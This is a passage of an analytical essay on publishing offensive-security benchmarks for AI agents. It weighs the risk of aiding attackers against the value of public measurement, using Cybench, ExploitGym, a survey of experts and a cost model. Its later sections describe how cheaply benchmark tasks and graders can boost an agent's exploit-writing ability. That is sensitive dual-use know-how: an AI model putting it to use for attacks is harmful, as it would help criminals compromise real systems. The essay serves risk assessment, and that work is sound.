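# Publishing offensive-security benchmarks for AI: the risk of helping attackers and the case for tests meant to be solved

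## What an offensive-security benchmark is, and why publishing one is a dilemma

An offensive-security benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a grader, that tests whether an AI system can find or exploit security weaknesses in software. University groups, security companies, AI developers and government institutes build them. The usual result is the percentage of tasks the system solved, which people use to compare models and track progress from year to year. Some builders publish everything, so anyone with a computer and a budget can run the test, while others keep the tasks private and report only scores.

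A weakness, usually called a vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that could let someone misuse it. An exploit is an input or program that uses a weakness to do something the system should not allow, such as reading another user's files. Turning a weakness into an exploit can be hard, and many weaknesses only ever crash the program. A zero-day is a weakness that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, so they have had no chance to fix it.

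These benchmarks mostly test agents. A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a model inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts, so it can run a command, see what happened and try something else.

### The parts of a task

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from professional-level competitions. A capture-the-flag task is a security exercise in which a player must obtain a hidden string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system. According to the Cybench announcement, 17 tasks come from a HackTheBox contest, 12 from SekaiCTF, 9 from Glacier and 2 from HKCert.

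One of the HKCert tasks is called MOTP, for "multiple one-time password". The vulnerable system is a small website with a login page and a second check that asks for one-time codes. It runs in a container, isolated software that behaves much like a separate computer, so attacking it should harm nobody. The website's code contains a username and password that should not be there, and a mistake in the second check lets a visitor skip the codes.

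The agent gets a copy of the website's files and a short instruction that names the server and the goal. The copy contains a dummy flag, and the real flag is only on the server, so the agent can plan an attack by reading the code but must carry it out to get the real flag. It works from another container running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security-testing programs, where it can type commands and contact the server.

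The grader compares the string that the agent submits with the real flag and awards 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about building such tests at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Ghanem (2025) says capture-the-flag tasks are so easy to mark because of this string match.

Finally, there is a reference solution, a script that solves the task from start to finish. Without one, evaluators can't tell whether a model scored zero because it was weak or because the task was broken. Zhang and colleagues added a reference solution to every task because many competition challenges are impossible to build or solve. An automated check reruns the scripts to confirm that the tasks still work.

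Cybench rates a task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it in the original contest, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In 2024, no model working without hints solved a task that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes, but newer models have far exceeded that limit. The benchmark also splits tasks into smaller questions for partial credit. On one task, MOTP, OpenAI's GPT-4o failed to name the file with the faulty check but answered the other questions correctly and still captured the flag.

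A benchmark score depends on both the model and its scaffold. In Cybench's tests, giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a terminal that kept its state between commands raised its score from 17.5% to 20%, but the same change lowered GPT-4o's from 17.5% to 10%. On 40 tasks, that is one more task solved and three fewer, too small a difference to put much weight on the exact figures but reason enough to ask which scaffold produced a score. The set of tasks can also vary. The *Cybench* package in Inspect Evals has only 39 because the licence on the MOTP task prevented its inclusion.

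### Five kinds of task

Capture-the-flag tasks are the least realistic of the common types. According to Ghanem, they tend to leave out operating systems other than Linux, networks in which some machines cannot reach others, false trails, and any monitoring that might catch the intruder. Four other types each include some of these features. The order below is rough, since a task can use real software and still stop well short of a real attack.

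**Reproducing a known weakness.** *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 weaknesses from 188 real software projects, all of which the maintainers had already repaired. The agent receives the code from before the repair and a written description of the weakness, and has to produce an input that triggers it. The grader checks that the input crashes the old version but not the repaired one, which is good evidence that the agent triggered the intended weakness and not some other bug. The benchmark has four levels of help, ranging from the code alone to the code with the description, a crash report and the repair itself. The highest level imitates a common real situation in which a fix is public, many users have not installed it yet, and attackers study it to learn what was wrong.

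*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can turn a known weakness into a working exploit, going from crashing a program to taking control of the machine. Each of its 898 tasks starts with an input that already triggers a real weakness in an ordinary program, in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, or in the core of Linux. The agent must run code that it has no permission to run, and proves it by fetching a flag that it could not otherwise reach. A second AI system then reads the record of the attempt to check that the agent used the intended weakness. The testers can also switch standard protections on or off. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* reports that the best model went from 157 exploits to 45 with protections on.

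Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, object that a pass-or-fail grade doesn't distinguish a model that never finds the faulty code from one that stops just short of full control. Their benchmark therefore records 16 separate capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to taking over the program.

**Attacking a simulated network.** A cyber range is a simulated network where a multi-step attack can run safely. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes its goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps across many machines. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that an Anthropic model was the first to finish, in three of its ten attempts. But the range had no active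 defenders and did not penalize actions that would trigger security alerts, so AISI says it cannot tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

**Finding a zero-day.** The tasks so far all have a known answer, but those in *Introducing CatastropheBench* (Valentine, 2026) do not. The agent gets the current release and source code of a widely used program, such as the Firefox browser or the nginx web server, with no hint of where to look. It succeeds only if it gets its own code to run inside the target. Nobody planted a weakness, and there may be no way in, so a score of zero is hard to interpret. A success is easier to interpret, but somebody then has to warn the maintainers. Tasks built on old weaknesses can also lead to new ones, as when agents working on CyberGym accidentally found ten zero-days.

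### Hill-climbing and saturation

Suppose a university group publishes a benchmark of 100 tasks, and the best model solves 30. Engineers at an AI company read the 70 failures and notice that their agent keeps losing track of which machines it has already searched. They add a notebook to the scaffold, and the score rises to 42. Then they write 500 practice tasks in the same style, each with an automatic grader, and train the model on them with a reward for every success. It now scores 80. Rival companies do the same. Two years later, five models score between 95 and 97, and the last three tasks are found to be unsolvable because their graders are broken.

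The engineers were hill-climbing, which means repeatedly changing a model or its tools to raise the score on a chosen benchmark. Their practice tasks are training environments, tasks with an automatic grader in which a model practises and earns a reward for success. The benchmark has reached saturation, which means the best systems score so close to the achievable maximum (97 in this example) that the score no longer separates them. With only 100 tasks, chance alone shifts a score that high by about two points in either direction, so the model with 97 may be no better than the model with 95.

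Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable *and* close to the highest score that seems reachable. If the top models cluster at a low score, the researchers call this stagnation, because a better model could still pull ahead. Nearly half of the 60 language benchmarks they examined had saturated. Those were general text benchmarks, so the share is weak evidence about security tests.

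The model in the example surely got somewhat better at security, since a notebook helps on any network. The effect of the 500 practice tasks is harder to judge, because they may have taught skills that carry over or only the habits of one test. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) suspect that knowing how capture-the-flag tasks are usually structured could raise a model's score even if it has never seen the tasks.

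### Why publishing is a dilemma

If a model's exploit-writing score jumps from 5% to 40%, its developer learns where the model is still weak and has to decide whether a general release needs extra safeguards. That decision depends partly on whether attackers or defenders would gain more. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) starts from that question.

A government tester may have only a short time with a model before release, and a score that can be compared directly with those of last year's models saves some of that time. But the score alone is not enough. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, says testers should also work out how the model's new ability changes a credible route to harm.

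For someone who keeps a hospital's computers running, a result of 40% means that the time between a public fix and a working attack is probably shrinking, and that updates can no longer wait until the end of the month. It does not mean that the same model can secure the hospital. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) point out in *CWE-bench* that a defender must find and fix every weakness, while an attacker needs only one.

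An attacker can use the same score to decide which model is worth paying for and, if the scaffold is public, can learn from it how to set the model up. Beginners may gain the most. *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, distinguishes between speeding up people who can already break into systems and enabling people who could not do so before.

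Without a shared test, only the AI companies and a few testers with early access know what the companies' models can do. But publishing one gives everyone, including attackers, a goal to work towards and perhaps practice material.

The goal and the practice material are separate problems. A public score is enough to create a goal, because companies like to rank first. Practice material comes from the tasks. A benchmark and a training environment both need a vulnerable system, a set of tools and an automatic grader, and Yan remarks on how closely the two resemble each other. A builder who keeps the tasks private, as Irregular does, gives away much less to practise on. But the published scores can still set a goal, and outsiders have to trust the builder's account of what they mean.

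People have argued about this for benchmarks of every kind. In the forum thread *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea*, which is mostly about tests of AI research skill, the original poster objects that a benchmark is most useful to whoever is building the AI, because it shows them where to improve. One commenter replies that the companies already have plenty of internal tests, so a public one mainly informs everyone else. Zhang and colleagues, who built Cybench, concede that releasing it "may accelerate development of stronger cybersecurity agents". They released it anyway, partly because similar tools were already public and partly because policymakers lacked evidence.

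Much depends on what the builder wants the score for. A measurement benchmark is meant only to show how capable systems are, not to be optimised for. The builder of a warning benchmark hopes for a score of zero and treats any success as an alarm. The builder of a target benchmark hopes developers will work to raise their scores until the benchmark saturates. ExploitGym is a measurement benchmark by its own account, since it states that a higher score does not make a model better or safer. CatastropheBench is a warning benchmark. Cybench is harder to place because it was built to measure a risk, but the paper also lists an expected benefit, encouraging better tools for testing one's own defences, as a reason to publish.

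## Deciding whether to build it: does a public benchmark speed up dangerous capabilities?

Builders of offensive-security benchmarks often admit that their work could help attackers. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), which covers both finding and repairing vulnerabilities, warns that its benchmark may make AI agents better at finding them and so lower the barrier to attacks. Its builders published it anyway because they think researchers need open measurements to design safeguards. The next builder still has to guess how much a new benchmark would speed up dangerous capabilities, and how much early warning of them would help.

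### How a benchmark could speed things up

A benchmark could speed up progress by showing developers where their models are weak, giving them a score to compete on, attracting investment, or helping those who are behind catch up.

A public benchmark could speed up dangerous capabilities most directly by showing developers where their models fail. A team that studies its model's failures on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark, can learn whether the model misunderstands the bug or understands it but cannot get past the protections. The usual reply is that AI companies would learn this anyway from their private tests, and they do have such tests. Irregular's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation* describes testing Anthropic's model on an extensive internal set of challenges. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) describes earlier work with the same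 firm, then called Pattern Labs, on tasks from single capture-the-flag challenges up to simulated networks.

But the companies still find public tests useful. According to Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), a small research team worked to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and repairing weaknesses, then checked the results on two public benchmarks, Cybench and CyberGym. With ten attempts per task, the model solved 76.5% of the Cybench tasks, against 35.9% for a model Anthropic had released that February. The company says tests built by outsiders help ensure it is not "teaching to our own tests". So a public benchmark gives a company with private tests a second check on whether its training worked, which is useful, but much less so than if the company had no tests of its own.

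A related reply is that a shortage of benchmarks does not hold progress back. Anthropic's account partly supports this, since it describes Claude's earlier security skills as by-products of building a generally useful assistant. Paul Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, likewise argued that recent progress had come mainly from larger and more efficient models and had depended little on researchers knowing in detail what models could do. He wrote this before companies trained models on automatically graded tasks at scale. Developers may now use a benchmark released with its grader to train models as well as to measure them, so the reply is weaker than it was.

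The effect on the race between companies is harder to assess. Nick Laing, a commenter in a 2026 forum thread on whether such work does more good than harm, says benchmarks add to the race by giving companies clear targets and a top place to compete for. Companies do advertise their rankings. Anthropic, for example, reported that Sonnet 4.5 set a new record of 28.9% on CyberGym under the public leaderboard's limit of $2 per weakness. But companies already compete on dozens of other tests, so one more leaderboard probably changes little unless it covers a skill that had none. Rivals also learn from a high score on a respected test that a method works, even if its owner explains nothing. One forum commenter suspected that OpenAI's results on two hard public tests, one of mathematics and one of abstract puzzles, would lead other researchers to copy its approach.

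Christiano thinks most of the acceleration from sharing information comes from increased interest and money. He gives two reasons not to worry too much about this. Companies were already spending so fast that they were running short of computing power and trained staff, so extra interest sped up progress less and less. And early spending uses up easy improvements that somebody would otherwise have made later. He guesses that speeding up AI agents by one day now slows later progress by half a day, though he considers anything from zero to 0.9 of a day reasonable. He also guesses that a day when AI is very powerful is worth about twice as much for safety work as a day now. On those figures, the time gained later roughly makes up for the time lost now.

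That calculation applies poorly to computer crime. Christiano was mainly discussing the risk that AI systems take control from humans, where extra time just before the danger is especially valuable. A criminal who gets a capable exploit-writing agent a month early does an extra month of damage, which slower progress afterwards does not undo. Still, a single security benchmark is unlikely to draw much more investment into an industry that already attracts so much.

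This author worries more that a public benchmark could help trailing developers catch up. A company without a security team cannot easily collect hundreds of real weaknesses, build a safe container for each and check that every task is solvable. A full public release gives it the finished work. The argument that companies already have private tests doesn't apply to this company, which has none. The effect is limited because the benchmark doesn't supply the computing power or the engineers needed to train a strong model.

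Christiano argues more broadly that outsiders gain more from this kind of information than AI companies do. People who work with models every day already know roughly what the models can do, while a government official needs it written down. He wants the tasks themselves shared as well as the scores, and makes a "wild guess" that the benefits are five to ten times as large as the downsides. One of these benefits is that companies would protect their models better against theft once they realised what a thief could do with them.

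There is some evidence that outsiders use public security tests. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, reports that the UK and US governments' AI institutes used Cybench when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. This doesn't show that the results changed any decision, but the institutes got a ready-made tool that they would otherwise have had to build.

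### What 30 specialists thought in 2023

Cybench exists partly because of a decision Ajeya Cotra made at Open Philanthropy in 2023. She wanted to offer grants for harder benchmarks of AI agents and for other research on what language models could do in the real world. She expected the work to bring powerful AI somewhat closer, which she considered harmful, but she thought the benefits were larger. Before going ahead, she surveyed people who might disagree, because she worried about the unilateralist's curse.

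Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use that name for a problem that arises when several well-meaning people can each take the same step alone. Suppose that several groups could each publish a benchmark, and that publishing would in fact do more harm than good. Each group estimates the value with some random error. Most get the sign right and hold back, but it takes only one that is too optimistic for the benchmark to come out. If each group has a probability *p* of wrongly judging the benchmark to be good, the probability that at least one of *N* groups publishes it is

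1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

When the true value of publishing is one standard deviation of the error below zero, the probability *p* that any one group judges it worth publishing is about 16%. The probability that at least one group publishes is about 50% with four groups and 58% with five. This happens even though no group in the model is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome.

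The formula assumes that the groups' errors are independent. Benchmark builders read many of the same papers and forum posts, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. Shared mistakes make it less likely that one group will be much more optimistic than the rest, but they also make agreement among the groups weaker evidence that they are right.

Cotra wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had spent years working full-time on reducing existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. Thirty replied. Asked for their first instinct, 16 liked the idea and 11 were torn. Asked for their considered view of the grants, leaving aside whether the money could do more elsewhere, they answered as follows:

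| Considered view | Replies |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Twenty-five of the 30 respondents also rated their own views as largely independent (4 or 5 out of 5). Even if all 17 people who did not reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favour.

Nate Soares was one of the four who had no idea. He thought there was a good chance that tests would give a false sense of security and fail to measure the real problems. He also thought that even a test that worked would not help much, because nobody had a workable plan for what to do once dangerous capabilities appeared. He would rather have seen the effort go into hard limits on capabilities. Oliver Habryka leaned positive but said that a lot depended on how much cutting-edge work on agents the grants would pay for or encourage. He thought that spending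 $5 million to train models on a large variety of game environments would be bad, but that projects costing under $1 million were probably good overall.

Habryka's example now looks like the most useful remark in the survey, because the training he worried about is close to what AI companies have since done with automatically graded tasks. A builder who publishes such tasks may contribute to that training without training a model. A third respondent, Jonathan Uesato, however, was even more confident about tests of dangerous capabilities than about general ones, because he thought they focused more on safety and did less to advance AI overall.

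The survey is a good record of what one community thought in 2023, but it is a poor guide to whether to publish an exploit-writing benchmark now. Cotra asked about measuring capabilities in general, and her grants covered more than security. She tried to choose respondents from several schools of thought, but all of them already worked on AI risk. She also told them in the invitation that she thought the benefits outweighed the harm, which may have influenced some who were torn. The respondents replied before training on graded tasks became routine.

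Open Philanthropy launched the call for benchmarks that November, and Cybench was one of the projects it funded. In a later call, Coefficient Giving asked for tests of cyberattack skill that cover an attack from start to finish and are hard enough that a high score would be strong evidence of danger. It also asked for guidance on how to avoid turning dangerous capabilities into optimisation targets. These requests conflict, because a task that more closely resembles a real attack provides better evidence of danger but is also more useful to anyone training a model to attack.

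### The later debate about capability tests

In *My pitch for the AI Village*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2025) defended a project that gives several AI agents a computer each and a shared open-ended goal, such as raising money for charity, and lets the public watch. He called it a loose, qualitative benchmark. He wrote that it could do net harm mainly by helping researchers at AI companies see what to fix. He backed it with $100,000 anyway, betting that people make better decisions when they can see what is coming.

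A commenter replied that capability tests probably do net harm by default, unless their builders work to stop AI companies from optimising against them, at a minimum by never giving the companies direct access. Kokotajlo asked whether that meant he should urge the companies to keep quiet about what their models can do. The commenter said no, because information that already exists is usually worth sharing. The commenter's concern was a test that a company can run again after each change to its model, which gives it steady feedback to optimise against. Kokotajlo granted that it matters whether the companies already have the information.

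The distinction between informing the public and helping engineers is more useful to a benchmark builder than most of the debate. A package that anyone can run overnight to get a score informs the public about as well as a one-off report that a model broke into a simulated network, but it gives engineers much more to work with.

Other critics doubt that the information from benchmarks does much good. *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* (Charlie Guthmann, 2026), where "EV" means expected value, started the thread in which Laing commented. It listed better forecasts and knowing when to raise the alarm among the benefits. Michael Dickens replied that people with power ignore such alarms. He said that Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had released their latest models even after finding that they might cross the companies' own danger thresholds. Laing thought benchmarking was probably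 harmful on balance and could be worthwhile only if it led to a slowdown or a change in policy. He expected either outcome to require an obvious leap in ability or a frightening incident, not a test result.

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, has similarly argued that scientific findings can't replace advocacy and have to come with recommendations and enforcement. Jim Babcock answered that tests also help experts understand their situation. His answer is persuasive in security, because a hospital can speed up its updates in response to a score even if politicians ignore it.

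Benchmark scores can also inform policy more than Dickens suggests. Coefficient Giving points to "if-then commitments", in which a company promises an action, such as pausing training until safeguards are ready, if its models reach a certain level of capability. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Companies can break such promises, but without a way to measure capability, nobody could tell when they applied.

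### Will AI companies try to raise these scores?

Some participants in the forum debates accept that benchmarks generally drive progress but make an exception for criminal skills. One commenter said he was not worried about developers of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking) working to raise their models' scores on bioterrorism or cybercrime. Another argued that companies pursue what makes money, and no customer would pay for purely dangerous skills. A third still worried about dishonest companies.

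The argument is plausible for biological weapons, but it no longer fits the facts in security, where customers pay for models that can find exploitable vulnerabilities. OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, introduces a model "trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities" while staying within the limits its users set. Its buyers are defenders, who need to know which of their weaknesses an attacker could use, and a working exploit is the most convincing proof. An attacker can use the same skill unchanged.

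Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, up from 32.1% for OpenAI's previous security model. The new model also wrote working exploits for 948 weaknesses in Linux, compared with 166 for an earlier general model that used the same research tools. These results show that OpenAI set out to improve the skill that ExploitGym measures, but not that it trained on ExploitGym's tasks or that the benchmark prompted the effort. The Linux figures suggest that OpenAI didn't need those tasks, since its model reproduced 1,724 Linux weaknesses in that test, nearly twice the number of tasks in ExploitGym.

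Other developers set different limits. Anthropic says that when it worked on Sonnet 4.5's security skills in 2025, it deliberately avoided improvements that clearly favour attackers, such as advanced exploitation and writing malware. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes stricter limits. Beam's developers remove exploit collections, malware code and practical attack guides from the training data, and train the model to refuse harmful requests. They still test it on capture-the-flag tasks, so a company can evidently measure an offensive skill without trying to increase it.

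The claim that developers will not optimize models for cybercrime is therefore true only in a narrow sense. Companies have little reason to train models for extortion or spreading malware, but they have good commercial reasons to train them to find weaknesses and prove that these are exploitable, which is what most offensive-security benchmarks test. A benchmark builder should assume that at least some companies will want a higher score.

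OpenAI's release also partly answers the doubt that measurements change anything. The company rated the model's security skills "Critical" under its own safety framework, up from "High" for the previous security model. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company limited the first release to a small number of approved customers because it was concerned about misuse. So evidence of a dangerous skill can affect who gets a model, at least when the company chooses to act on it. A public benchmark probably wasn't needed for that, given how much testing OpenAI did itself.

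### A worked example

Suppose a university group has built 300 exploit-writing tasks with an automatic grader and is deciding whether to publish everything. The numbers below are assumptions chosen to show how the decision works.

At some point attackers will have an AI agent that reliably writes working exploits. Defenders will be ready for it later, with faster updates and better monitoring, and each month in between causes $100 million in damage. Publishing the benchmark gives attackers their agent sooner, because someone uses the tasks to improve a model or its scaffold. It also gives defenders three more months of warning, because they can watch the scores rise. They will not use all of it, so we assume that each month of warning makes them ready 0.4 months sooner, or 1.2 months in total.

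Months of damage avoided = (0.4 × 3) − months by which attackers get the agent sooner

Publishing prevents 0.7 months of damage ($70 million) if attackers gain half a month, but adds 0.8 months ($80 million) if they gain two.

Whether publishing produces a gain or a loss depends on how much time attackers gain and how much of the warning defenders use. It doesn't depend on the damage per month, as long as the early months are about as damaging as the later ones, because doubling that damage only doubles the gain or loss. Two builders who disagree about how terrible AI-assisted attacks will be can therefore still agree on whether to publish.

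The first of those numbers depends on who uses the benchmark. The table shows three cases separately, each based on the assumption that attackers end up using whatever that group produces. The last column gives the share of the warning that defenders would have to turn into earlier readiness if publishing is to break even.

| Who uses the tasks | Time attackers gain | Result if defenders use 40% of the warning | Result if they use 10% | Break-even share |
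|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI company | 0.1 months | $110 million saved | $20 million saved | 3% |
| Criminal group | 0.5 months | $70 million saved | $20 million lost | 17% |
| Trailing AI company | 2 months | $80 million lost | $170 million lost | 67% |

The leading company gains almost nothing because it already has tests and tasks of its own. The criminal group probably cannot afford to train a large model, but it can use the tasks to tune a scaffold around a model that it rents or downloads. The trailing company gains most, since it can afford to train a model and had nothing this good to train it on. If it then lets anyone download the trained model, nobody can monitor how people use the model or withdraw it later.

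If Dickens and Laing are right that people mostly ignore test results, the 10% column applies, and publishing does harm in the criminal group's case as well. Anyone arguing for publication needs some reason to think that particular defenders will act on the scores, and could start by asking a few of them what they would do differently at scores of 20%, 50% and 80%.

The three results should not be added together, because attackers who already have one capable agent do not do twice as much damage when they get a second. The most important result is the one for whichever source would reach them first. If attackers cannot get leading companies' models but can freely download a trailing company's model, the bottom row deserves the most weight. That supports keeping the tasks away from trailing developers, which is a weaker conclusion than not building the benchmark.

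The threshold for publishing should be higher still because of the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious each group should be when several could act and the true value of such projects varies about as much as the groups' errors do. With two groups, each should go ahead only if its estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four, the threshold is one standard deviation. If the university group's estimates are typically wrong by about a month, and three other groups could publish something similar, it should publish only if the expected saving is at least one month. The leading company's case just passes, at 1.1 months. The criminal group's case, at 0.7, seemed to favor publishing but now falls short. The group could also ask the other three for their estimates first. This might take a week, but nobody can recall the tasks once they are public.

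## Estimating how much practice material the benchmark gives away

In the example of the university group, a trailing AI company gained two months from 300 exploit-writing tasks. The two months was a guess, but researchers have run enough training experiments since 2025 to support a better estimate. Their results depend at least as much on the kind of task as on the number of tasks.

### How a test becomes a training environment

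A tester gives an agent a task, lets it work and records the grader's result. Training follows the same steps for each task, but also turns the result into a reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. It then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make whatever the model did in its successful attempts slightly more likely.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi on its models of that name, describes a common version of this. The model attempts each task 16 times, and the training program compares each attempt's reward with the average. If 4 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below it. The update favours what the model did in the 4 successes over what it did in the 12 failures. But if all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed,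 every attempt is exactly average and the model learns nothing.

If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each try, the chance that 16 tries include both a success and a failure is

1 − *p*^16 − (1 − *p*)^16

That is 99% when *p* is 25%, but only 15% when *p* is 1%. So the best practice tasks are those the model already solves sometimes.

There are simpler ways to use a grader. A developer can run a model on the tasks, keep the attempts that the grader accepts, and train the same model or another one to imitate them. Someone who can't afford any training can still use the grader to choose between different instructions or scaffolds. Neither use needs a human to mark the answers, because a public benchmark supplies the grader. *Mastermind* (2026) describes a model that learns to propose strategies for triggering known weaknesses, with CyberGym's intermediate milestones as graded feedback.

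### What training needs and what measurement needs

Training and measurement both need an accurate grader. Xiaomi found CyberGym's grader too unreliable to train on, partly because it can reject a correct answer when an incomplete repair leaves the program still crashing. Xiaomi wrote a stricter check and used the same method to correct faulty CyberGym tasks before testing its own models. A builder who fixes such errors improves both the measurement and the practice material. Partial credit also serves both purposes. An evaluator can use the 16 capabilities that ExploitBench records to see how far a model got, and a developer could use them to reward progress on tasks the model can't yet finish.

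Beyond that, the two needs differ, first in the number of tasks. If the tasks are independent, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points with 40 tasks, 1.7 with 898 and 0.5 with 10,000. Going from 898 tasks to 10,000 therefore reduces the standard error by only about one point, but gives a developer eleven times as many tasks to practise on.

An evaluator wants tasks that the best models still fail, because those leave room for scores to rise, while a trainer wants to start with easy tasks. Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025), in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, generated 5,000 code-breaking puzzles but trained only on the easy ones. On hard puzzles the model succeeded so rarely that it learned only to earn the small rewards for correct formatting. *VAST* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks usually come as fixed bundles,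 so users can't vary the number of steps needed to reach a weakness while keeping the weakness the same. Its own tasks allow this, which helps an evaluator find where a model fails but would help a trainer at least as much.

A measurement is also better when nobody has seen the tasks, whereas training requires access to them. Realism improves a measurement too, but training benefits from easy resets, which real targets don't offer. A real login page may lock an account after several wrong guesses, while a container starts afresh every time. An attacker who will get only one try at a real network has to practise somewhere else first, and could do so on a downloadable benchmark.

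### What eight GPU-hours can buy

That last point comes from Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), whose paper *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* examines how much an attacker could improve an agent with little money and no outside help. Their agent used Qwen2.5-Coder, a model anyone can download, and their main benchmark was InterCode CTF, a set of 100 tasks from a contest for high-school students. They removed 10 unsolvable tasks, then used 54 of the rest for practice and 36 for testing.

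The unmodified agent solved 58% of the test tasks on a single try. The researchers raised that to more than 81% by spending less than $36 on eight hours of computing with an H100, a chip for AI data centres.

The most effective method involved no training. After each failed attempt, the model read the record of its failure and rewrote its own instructions, for up to 15 rounds. So the headline figure compares one try with a series of graded tries at the same task. It is good evidence that an automatic grader is valuable to an attacker, but weak evidence that practising on one set of tasks helps with another.

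A smaller experiment in the same study is closer to that question. Wei and colleagues trained the model on 33 of its own successful runs from the practice tasks, and it then did better on the 36 test tasks. The training took about seven of the eight hours. But both groups of tasks came from the same contest, so this shows transfer only between very similar tasks. Longer training also made the model's attempts more alike, and extra attempts then helped less.

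### How much carries over to other tests

In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained on one collection of tasks and tested on three others. They took 658 capture-the-flag tasks from a public teaching archive, excluding any that also appeared in the tests. Two models solved 274 of them, producing 486 successful runs. The researchers then trained Qwen3-32B, another downloadable model, to imitate those runs.

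The same team had also tried training without any working tasks. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from 6,188 write-ups, the explanations that contestants publish after a competition. One model played the contestant, and a second, which could see the write-up, made up the computer's replies. This produced 9,464 simulated runs for training the same Qwen model.

| Test | Before training | After 486 real runs | After 9,464 simulated runs |
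|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode CTF (91 tasks, high school) | 65.9% | 83.5% | 82.4% |
| NYU CTF Bench (192 tasks, university) | 4.7% | 10.4% | 13.5% |
| Cybench (40 tasks, professional) | 5.0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| All 323 tasks | 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% |

Practice on old competition tasks clearly carried over to other competitions. The gain on Cybench is a rough figure, since it amounts to five more tasks out of 40, but results improved on all three tests. With real tasks, the average rose almost linearly with the number of runs and showed no sign of levelling off at 486. Withholding the vulnerable systems may not prevent training, since write-ups alone did slightly better (last column). But that took nearly twenty times as many examples, so training on working tasks still required much less material.

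Written solutions also help models solve more of the working tasks. When Zhuo and colleagues gave models a relevant write-up as a hint, the average number of tasks solved rose from 168 to 217. A builder who publishes reference solutions therefore gives away more useful practice material than one who publishes only the tasks.

Transfer is strong when the training tasks require the same skill as the test. In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) turned public vulnerability records into tasks and trained a Qwen 3.5 model on successful runs. Its score on CyberGym rose from 29.6% to 58.1%, with one hour per task both times. In *CVE-Factory* (2026), training on more than 1,000 rebuilt vulnerabilities raised Qwen3-32B's score on LiveCVEBench from 5.3% to 35.8%. Some of what the model learned was more general. After training on an earlier batch of tasks in Python, JavaScript and Go, it solved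 six tasks in C, up from none, and improved at debugging tasks unrelated to security.

Xiaomi's results give an idea of how quickly transfer weakens as tasks become less like the ones used in training. About 4% of the tasks in its main training run were security tasks. In all of those, the model had to trigger a known weakness, as in CyberGym, but never had to write a full exploit. The table compares Xiaomi's previous large model with its two new ones, of which Flash is the smaller.

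| Test (%) | Previous model | New Flash | New Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (trigger a known weakness) | 40.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro (trigger a complex weakness) | 17.7 | 47.5 | 66.3 |
| ExploitBench (progress towards full control) | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 |
| ExploitGym (working exploit) | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 |

Much else changed between the two generations, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the security tasks. Comparing the new models is more useful. Flash and Pro do equally well on crash tasks, which both had practised, but Pro solves three times as many tasks on ExploitGym. Practice seems to have brought both models close to the top score on the crash test, while exploit-writing still depended heavily on general capability. If so, a benchmark of crash tasks gives away rather little exploit-writing skill, and a developer who wants that skill has good reason to look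 for exploit tasks.

### Companies that train on these tasks or sell them

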